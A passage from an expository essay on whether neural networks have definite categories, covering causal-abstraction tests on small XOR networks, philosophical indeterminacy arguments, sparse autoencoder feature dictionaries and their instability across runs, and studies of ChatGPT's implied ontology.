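Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. Then h₁ means "at least one input is on", h₂ means "both are on", and the output is "h₁ and not h₂". If we instead set the cut-off at 1.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, then h₁ means "both are on", h₂ means "at least one input is on", and the output is "h₂ and not h₁". Each reading gives the right value for every unit on all four inputs, so both pass the test for interpreting a circuit.

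We can tell them apart with interventions. In the next table, h₁ comes from one input and h₂ from another, and y counts as 1 if it is above 0.5.

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Network's answer | If h₁ is "at least one" | If h₁ is "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

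The first reading predicts all six answers correctly and the second gets all six wrong. So the second reading describes the network's activations accurately but is wrong about how the network uses them.

h₁ might also mean "how many inputs are on", since its values are 0, 1 and 2. A search limited to 0s and 1s would miss this third reading. Changing h₁ from 1 to 2 always raises y by 3 but never changes the yes-or-no answer. If only that answer matters, the network makes no use of the difference between one and two. But if a later part of a larger network used the exact value of y, "how many" would be the better reading. So even in this tiny network, what a unit means depends on what we count as the network's output.

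### Whether the counts exaggerate

Some of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted differ very little. They published all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. These use only six sets of cut-offs, each with four sets of names for the logic functions. Interpretations with the same cut-offs assign the same 0s and 1s to every unit on every input. They differ only for combinations of values that never occur when the network runs normally, and interventions might settle some of those differences.

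The algorithm-first search was also stricter than it looks from the totals. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four had a location that passed. Two of these are "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent and use the same units with some of the labels reversed. The other two are related in the same way, but they check a second time that at least one input is on. The four could therefore fairly be counted as two algorithms. The location was still ambiguous, because "at least one" could be in either of two units.

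These corrections make the problem smaller but don't remove it. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

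It's hard to know what this implies for language models, because nobody can list all their circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of units that a researcher might report as the explanation of a language model's answer. When the model had low confidence in its answer, there was often more than one subset that could produce the answer on its own. This was less common when confidence was high. That suggests the ambiguity in trained language models varies from case to case, at least within groups of units already selected by someone.

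### Rabbits, teaspoons and free mappings

All these tests have the same general form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it, with slightly different symbols, as

τ(N after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

Here N is the network, H is the proposed algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. An explanation therefore consists of an algorithm and a translation, and the evidence tests them only together. Someone who prefers a different algorithm can try to make it fit by changing the translation, much as the second layer of the clinic network compensated for the rotated hidden layer.

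Quine made a similar argument about human language. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when there is a rabbit nearby. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) points out that the word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position. More examples would rule out some of these. But Quine also considered "undetached rabbit part", and wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one, so pointing can't distinguish them. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist first has to translate the words for "is the same as", and could translate them as "belongs to the same rabbit as" without changing any of the answers. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy, or inscrutability, of reference.

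Demichelis compares Quine's linguist to an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. The comparison is helpful, but it obscures the fact that only the classifier's ambiguity can be resolved by experiment. A photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier was responding to wolves or to snow, but no photograph contains a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts. The XOR network resembles the rabbit case. We can treat a high h₁ as "at least one" or a low h₁ as "neither", and no experiment could decide between these, though the choice matters little.

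We learn almost nothing from a description of structure if any translation is allowed. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued the year before that science can reveal only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning how things are related but not what the things or the relations are. Suppose our whole theory is that there are three things and that some relation arranges them in a chain. A teaspoon, the Moon and the city of Lima fit this theory. In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so the pairs (teaspoon, Moon) and (Moon, Lima) are a relation that arranges the three in a chain. Any other three things would fit too, so we learn from the theory only how many things there are.

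The same trick works on a hidden layer. Suppose a unit in a network with random weights has activations 0.3, 1.7, 2.2 and 4.1 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If any grouping of activations can count as a category, then "at least one" is {1.7, 2.2, 4.1}, "both" is {4.1}, and XOR is {1.7, 2.2}. These groupings are available whenever the four activations differ, even if the unit hasn't computed any of these functions.

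The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes an obvious reply to Newman, which is to allow only relations that are natural or that matter causally. Critics object that theories can also make important claims about relations that aren't natural. The causal version looks promising for neural networks because interventions test for causes. The groups {1.7, 2.2, 4.1} and {4.1} might describe the random network's activations without predicting what the network does when someone changes those activations.

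### A map to an algorithm that the network does not run

Causal tests turn out not to be enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task, and the match will pass every interchange intervention. The proof makes some assumptions:

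- the possible inputs can be numbered off in a list, as pieces of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some possible activations that would lead to each output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the translation identify which input the network received, and therefore what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. The third lets it map an intervention to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation can therefore perform most of the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to represent different inputs differently and be capable of producing each output.

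Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. In one task, a language model has to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", with "Juana" as the right answer. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Of the models tested, only the two larger ones had learned the task. Yet with a complex enough nonlinear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step, although the model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps.

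These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They also show that the theorem guarantees less in practice than it might seem to. In a task of judging whether two pairs of objects match, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. The score stayed near 50%, even with the nonlinear translation. They suspect the translation was too small to learn this case.

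*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for interpreting networks have this weakness. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

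The paper gives an equivalent for AI. It searched a language model with random weights for signs of whether each of 300 film reviews was favourable. Several of the model's internal quantities correlated with the answer, and a probe did better than chance. The correlations disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe succeeded for a different reason, which is that random weights preserve some information about the input, as in the untrained Othello network, and the probe itself can learn from it which words appear in bad reviews.

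The paper first proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only what the trained network adds. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It's a sensible minimum, and the Othello researchers had made a similar comparison in 2022. But it can't be used to choose between two interpretations that both fit the trained network much better than the random one.

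An explanation of an untrained network is not necessarily spurious. Méloux and colleagues found several interpretations for networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic function such as XOR. Those networks did compute the function, so it is reasonable to ask how. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues found an algorithm that perfectly matched random language models, although those models could not do the task.

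### Restricting the mapping

Most researchers respond by restricting which translations are allowed, usually to linear ones such as rotations. With linear translations, Sutter and colleagues no longer found perfect matches in random language models. The match with the task's algorithm roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

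An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why some restriction is attractive. The task is to determine whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that the objects are identical within both pairs or within neither. One algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. A different circuit checks the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects. It never checks the second pair. But the second pair is identical exactly when the circuit's two results agree, so under a free enough translation, the circuit represents whether the second pair is identical. To change the supposed result for the first pair and leave the other alone, an experimenter would have to rewrite the way the circuit computes its answer. Many people would say that "the second pair is identical" isn't one of this circuit's categories.

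Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but not that this explains much about the circuit. In a real network trained on the same task, a rotation was enough to find the results for both pairs. That is better evidence that the network has these categories, if rotations are the right translations to allow.

Networks may not always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results. Restricting the allowed translations also may not leave a single interpretation. The translations in the XOR experiments were already very limited, because the circuit search gave each unit one cut-off, but thousands of interpretations still passed. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't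 settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

With stronger assumptions, one can prove that the answer is unique. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) considers networks that learn to optimally label data produced by hidden variables. It proves that each unit encodes exactly one of these variables if the labels determine the variables, activations can't be negative, and the network has to keep its total activity low. Before applying the theorem to a given network, one has to establish that the network meets these conditions. So restricting the translation mostly moves the indeterminacy into the choice of restriction, though independent evidence about how networks store information can still justify that choice.

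### Asking for new inputs

A translation that works only on the examples used to find it has probably memorised them. The earlier perfect scores in the Juana and Kristi experiment came from testing the translation on new sentences with names already used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested on completely different names, the translation no longer matched.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation the main test of a good explanation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage pairs of up and down arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments on language models in which linearly encoded variables helped predict answers to altered questions, such as ones with prices in Turkish lira.

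This reply removes some of the indeterminacy, because readings that make the same predictions about the old inputs can make different ones about new inputs, and the network's behaviour then counts against at least one reading. New inputs can separate the wolf reading from the snow reading, but no test can separate readings that make the same predictions about every possible input and intervention, as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" do about every rabbit.

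It also requires deciding which new inputs are fair. Few people would object to new names. But if the XOR network received inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, h₁ and h₂ would both be 1 and the output would be 1, as though exactly one input were on. One could take this as evidence that the network adds its inputs, or dismiss it because XOR is not defined for 0.5. The categories we attribute to the network therefore depend partly on what we count as the same task.

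### Treating interpretations as the same

Several interpretations that fit the same network may be one interpretation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" should be equivalent, as long as we are allowed to reverse the labels on the units.

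Sun and Toneva use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without identifying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They use a measure based on linear translations to compare a network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network. The variant should nearly always be closer if the two networks work differently, but only about half the time if they work in the same way. The score runs from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second.

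They tried it on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They had built these networks by hand to use six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, so they knew which networks used the same method. Those networks got high scores. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score also reflected broad similarities. On the task with Juana and Kristi, language models from two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within their families and 0.13 across them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

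These results are encouraging, but Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the criterion depends on two choices, the level of detail of the interpretation and the set of allowed translations. If all translations are allowed and the interpretation is only "this produces the right outputs", every network that produces them is an implementation, and the criterion can't distinguish between them. The test also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter to the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had identified, but the XOR experiments show that a network can have many circuits that work equally well.

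So the criterion removes differences that were only in wording, and the remaining ones become differences in the choice of level and translations. It also answers a narrower question than the one about ontology. If two networks that play Simon's card game scored high on the test, that would suggest they choose their moves in the same way, but we still wouldn't know whether they were adding numbers or looking for lines.

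## Feature dictionaries: whether a language model's categories can be listed

In the experiments so far, researchers had to propose a category, such as a force, a player's disc or "at least one input is on", before they could test for it. Nobody could do this for everything a language model deals with, so researchers have tried to produce a list of categories automatically by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. This gives them a dictionary of thousands or millions of internal patterns, which they can inspect and label one by one. Some hoped that a good enough dictionary would be the model's own list of categories.

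### Three animals in two dimensions

Labelling the model's units instead would not be enough, because there are too few of them. GPT-2 Small is an old language model that researchers still experiment on. Its residual stream has 768 numbers for each word, but the model can write about far more than 768 things. A network can represent more properties than it has numbers through superposition, in which each property has its own direction and the directions overlap.

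Feature dictionaries rely on adding activations together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. There are many more kinds of object than the network has dimensions, but any one picture contains only a few of them.

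Suppose that the veterinary clinic's network has two hidden units and has to carry the numbers of dogs, cats and rabbits. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

```
dogs      ( 1,    0    )
cats      (-0.5,  0.87 )
rabbits   (-0.5, -0.87 )
```

The activations for a visit are the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its direction. We can read off the number of dogs by multiplying the activations by the "dogs" direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

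| Visit | Activations | Dogs, cats, rabbits before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dogs | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 cats | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 2 dogs and 2 cats | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 of each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact as long as each visitor brings only one kind of animal. When a visitor brings two kinds, the counts come out too low, and one of each gives the same reading as an empty waiting room. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for properties that rarely occur together.

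### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap without knowing the directions in advance. Its encoder turns the activations h into a strength for each dictionary entry, and its decoder tries to rebuild h by adding up the entries' directions in those strengths:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the entries' directions, usually fixed at length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the loss

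‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where m is the number of entries. The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other is a sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many entries at once. In the clinic, a dictionary with the three animal directions turns (2, 0) into the strengths 2, 0 and 0, and back into (2, 0).

Other dictionaries can rebuild the activations equally well. One with four entries that point right, left, up and down makes no errors either, but it needs two entries for cats or rabbits. With λ = 0.1, the losses are:

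| Visit | Animal entries used | Loss | Compass entries used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dogs | dogs 2 | 0.20 | right 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 cats | cats 2 | 0.20 | left 1, up 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 rabbits | rabbits 2 | 0.20 | left 1, down 1.73 | 0.27 |

So the penalty favours the animals, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels for them. Klindt and colleagues argue more generally that if a network combines properties by adding directions, and few enough properties are present at a time, sparse methods can recover the original properties, though not their order.

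A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. Whatever the design, people or another language model then read the passages where an entry is strongest and write a label for it. Researchers usually call the entries "features".

### The hope for a complete list

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did much to popularise the method. In 2022 they hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Paulo and Belrose (2025) quote this line in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, along with a reason for wanting such a list, which is that it might let someone check that a model will never lie.

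In 2023 Anthropic published dictionaries for a very small language model and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features". The results already gave some reason to doubt this. One entry responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, but a larger dictionary had three entries in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. When the researchers raised the bridge entry to many times its usual strength, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This behavior matched the entry's label and made the conjecture much easier to believe.

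In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a list of a model's categories would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its entries could not be divided into smaller ones. They tested whether feature dictionaries provide such a list, using eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries.

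### What a larger dictionary adds

They matched each entry in the dictionary of 1,536 to the entry in the dictionary of 768 with the most similar direction, and counted the larger dictionary's entry as new if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less. One new entry responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match, which responded to words like "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35.

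They then copied the larger dictionary's entries into the smaller one, one at a time, to see whether it rebuilt the activations better. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post about the same dictionaries, give the counts:

| Entry copied | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| New | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing entry | 281 | 598 |

Adding the new entries to the smaller dictionary nearly always helped, so they carried information it lacked. Adding most of the others did harm, because they duplicated information it already had. For this pair, 657 of 1,536 entries were new, or 43%, although the post's summary gives 35% and people often cite about a third. The share also depends on the cut-off, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary.

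A larger dictionary can include categories that a small one leaves out, but it also uses extra entries for combinations of categories. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, and a blue square uses two of them. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have a single entry for blue squares, halfway between the two directions. That entry needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The sparsity penalty that favoured entries for dogs, cats and rabbits therefore also favours one for blue squares, even if the model deals with colour and shape separately.

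To look for compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in a dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average, chosen from a set of 2,304. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time.

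The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave much of the Einstein entry unexplained. Something can also have parts and still be a category. Chemists can break water down into hydrogen and oxygen, but they still need the category of water. The experiment is evidence against the idea that dictionary entries are the smallest units, but Einstein may well be one of the categories the model uses.

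A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post asked whether, when one entry splits into three, the new entries are alternatives, like breeds of dog, or components that mix, like the red, green and blue in a screen colour. One could check how often the new entries are active together, since alternatives hardly ever would be. Only alternatives would give a tree of kinds and subkinds that a knowledge engineer would recognise as an ontology. The reply was that a single entry for weekdays in the smallest dictionary had become separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one of the largest, which sounds like a split into alternatives.

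### Same model, same data, different dictionary

Paulo and Belrose kept the dictionary size fixed and changed only the random starting values for training. Because the order of entries is arbitrary, they paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%.

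Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of entries found in just one of them. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the others. Some of these entries were easy to label, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in another dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

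The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the sparsity penalty than with TopK, and Leask and colleagues, who used a penalty, found close matches for 94% of entries in dictionaries of the same size. However, repeatable results aren't necessarily correct, since a design with a strong bias would produce the same error every time.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to study which entries are lost between runs. About 52% of entries turned up in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% turned up in 5% or fewer. Removing stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to be about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. More training reduced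 their share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

The directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 came back in nearly every dictionary, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but represented it with different directions. This may not explain every unstable entry in a real model, but it shows that two dictionaries can describe the same space with different entries.

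### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A clear label may not show that a dictionary entry is real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for trained Pythia models with dictionaries for Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each entry from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether other passages had the right words marked. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions scored about as well whether the model was trained or random. In the smallest models, random weights gave lower scores.

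As in the dead-salmon experiment, the random models' activations still reflected which words were in the text, and most of their entries responded to just one word or a few. When Heap and colleagues instead kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract categories. An accurate label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the category the label describes.

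Repeating the training was a better check than scoring the labels, at least for GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable entries disappeared when they used a randomly initialised copy of the model, but the labels still scored well.

### Each design expects a certain shape

A standard dictionary entry is active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places puppies, adult dogs and old dogs at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, and nothing else in the activations separates them. One entry can respond only to old dogs, with a boundary at 2.5, and another only to puppies, with a boundary at 1.5. But no entry can respond only to adult dogs, however much the model relies on that category.

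*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumptions about concepts built into several designs. In the standard design and a variant called JumpReLU, the assumption is that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. In TopK, the assumptions are that concepts lie at different angles and, because TopK always uses the same number of entries, that they need equally many dimensions.

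They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In one test, the standard design and JumpReLU had entries that picked out a cluster perfectly if a flat boundary could separate it. For a cluster without such a boundary, their best entries scored below 0.5 on F1, which combines how many cases an entry catches with how often it is right. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only if k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

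Hindupur and colleagues then introduced their own design, SpaDE, whose entries respond to activations near a stored point. It picked out both kinds of cluster perfectly. In an image network, some of its entries exactly matched classes such as tench (a fish) and French horn. But SpaDE is built on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes divided one cluster in two. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the right design for every purpose, and they doubt that there is one.

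To choose a suitable autoencoder, anyone looking for a model's categories therefore needs to know roughly how the model arranges them, which is part of what they wanted to learn from the autoencoder. The same problem arose with the tiny logic networks, where the choice of allowed translations largely determined which interpretations passed.

### Seven days on a circle

Some categories may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, so adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Their experiments altering the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles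 for this kind of addition.

Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as two separate one-dimensional features only if, after some rotation, its two parts vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might meet the first condition, and breeds of dog the second. The circle meets neither, since, for example, if a day's first coordinate is 1, its second has to be 0.

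Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, by grouping entries that pointed in similar directions. If a dictionary has an entry for each day of the week, the labels list the seven days but don't show their order, which is in the angles between the entries. An ontology includes relations as well as things, so even a perfect list of entries would leave part of it out.

Quantities that vary smoothly are even harder to list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents colours, temperatures, years and other concepts that lie along curves or curved surfaces. A few dictionary entries could in principle cover each concept, but the dictionaries used many more, and their entries overlapped. For years, some entries responded to a particular last digit and others to a particular decade, so a year like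 1984 was split between an entry for its last digit and another for the eighties.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several earlier disappointing results. There are many equally good ways to cover a curve with short pieces, so different runs produce different entries. Pushing the activations along one entry's direction soon takes them off the curve, which would explain why changing single entries often works poorly. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the model's answers changed smoothly.

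Researchers can also read too much into a curve. They draw the weekday circle through activations for only seven days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points in between represent times between days. If the circle represented continuous time, adding "late" to Monday should move the activations most of the way to Tuesday's. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a time of day moved a weekday's activations by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved them by similar amounts. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while pushing them in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one or two hours.

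They also moved the activations around the circle in equal steps in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother near the output, which may be why Bhalla and colleagues, who used a later layer, saw a gradual transition. So a list of seven categories is fairly accurate for weekdays, as long as it includes their order. This may not be true of temperature or colour, which have values in between.

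### A useful description need not be the only one

Despite these problems, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still gives sparse autoencoders a central place among methods for finding features. It lists duplicated entries, splitting and instability between runs among their known failures, and counts "the ontology question" among the field's open problems. Several newer methods keep the dictionary but stop relying on single entries. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They found a group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had thought to look for. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the stable entries from many runs into one dictionary. After some further training, it rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary.

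Defenders of the method can fairly say that it was always unreasonable to demand a unique dictionary. A map of a country's counties and a map of its river basins can both be correct. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task. A researcher who wants to remove a model's knowledge of some subject can use any entries that work for that purpose, even if another run would have produced different ones.

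Successful interventions like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge are also evidence, because they show that the direction affects the model's output in the way its label predicts. No label for a random network could pass that test. But passing it doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's units. In the original clinic network, which had one hidden unit for dogs and another for cats, raising both by 1 adds two animals to the total and leaves the surplus of dogs unchanged. The label "one dog and one cat" predicts this result, yet nobody would conclude that the network has a category for such pairs.

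A model may have definite categories even if different runs produce different dictionaries. A better method might find a unique list, and the stable half of GPT-2's entries gives some reason to think that part of one exists. But where runs agree on a plane and not on its axes, there may be no fact about which axes are the model's own. The model could still have an ontology there. If every accurate dictionary preserves the difference between Monday and Tuesday, and changing that difference changes the model's answers, then the model distinguishes the two days, however a particular dictionary describes them.

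The safety check that made a complete list attractive is harder to defend. Failing to find an entry about lying in a dictionary would not show that the model lacks the category, because a larger dictionary, or the same one retrained from a different random start, might contain one.

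## What language models say exists, and what they rely on

Unlike the networks discussed so far, language models can answer questions in sentences. Quine designed his test for sentences, so anyone can apply it to the replies without looking inside the network. If a model writes "Some shadows are longer than others", the text is true only if there are shadows. But a sentence has the same commitments no matter who or what produced it. "The ghosts in this house are friendly" is true only if there are ghosts, even if it was painted on a door for a film by someone who doesn't believe in them.

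### Monkeys, hammers and shadows

In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) collected the ontological commitments in ChatGPT's answers when it ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They used a version of the entailment account of commitment. They define a text's ontology as a set of statements about how the kinds of things the text is committed to are related, which should agree with the text as far as possible.

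Asking for the ontology directly did not work. When they asked ChatGPT for the most general categories it used, it listed categories from the philosophical literature, and small changes in the question produced a different list. So they asked ordinary questions and noted which categories turned up in the answers. Asked how a monkey differs from a hammer, ChatGPT answered that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object. They then tried these categories on new cases, such as shadows, or asked how a monkey differs from the monkey's behaviour. They varied the wording and kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently. The main part of the result was this tree:

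```
entity
├─ concrete entity
│  ├─ object
│  │  ├─ natural: living (birds) or non-living (stones)
│  │  └─ artificial (tools)
│  └─ occurrence
│     ├─ action (a kickflip)
│     └─ phenomenon, including behaviour (birds flying south)
├─ abstract entity
│  ├─ concept
│  ├─ value
│  ├─ process (photosynthesis)
│  └─ characteristic
└─ feature, abstract or concrete (the roundness of one apple)
```

Knowledge engineers would recognise much, but not all, of this. In ChatGPT's answers, a kickflip is concrete, but a ride on a skateboard is abstract because it is a process, even though it consists of actions like kickflips. The answers also implied that a duck and the table it sits on do not make up a third object. When Köhler and Neuhaus asked about this directly, ChatGPT's answer allowed for a "duck/table", but only as an abstract construct.

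Some questions got conflicting answers:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a shadow a concrete entity? | Yes | Not in the sense that a physical object is |
| Is litter an artefact? | Yes | No |
| Is a glacier an object or an occurrence? | An object | An occurrence |
| Kirk Douglas is Michael Douglas's father. Does it follow that Kirk Douglas exists? | Yes | He no longer exists physically |

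Most of these conflicts are about classification. The answer that denied that a shadow is concrete still stated that shadows exist, so both answers are committed to shadows and differ only on where they belong in the tree. The conflict over Kirk Douglas, who is dead, is more fundamental because it concerns whether a true sentence about a past person requires that person to exist.

Contradictions are also a problem for the definition. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a transcript containing both "shadows are concrete" and "shadows are not concrete" would be committed to the existence of unicorns. Köhler and Neuhaus avoid this in practice by leaving out categories that ChatGPT used inconsistently, which makes the tree look more stable than the answers were.

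They conclude that the model itself has no ontology. A parrot that has learned to say "There are possible worlds!" holds no view about possible worlds, and they think the same is true of a language model, especially one whose answers change with the wording of the question. Yet they also warn that the categories ChatGPT lists on request are not necessarily the ones "it actually uses", which seems to imply that it uses some.

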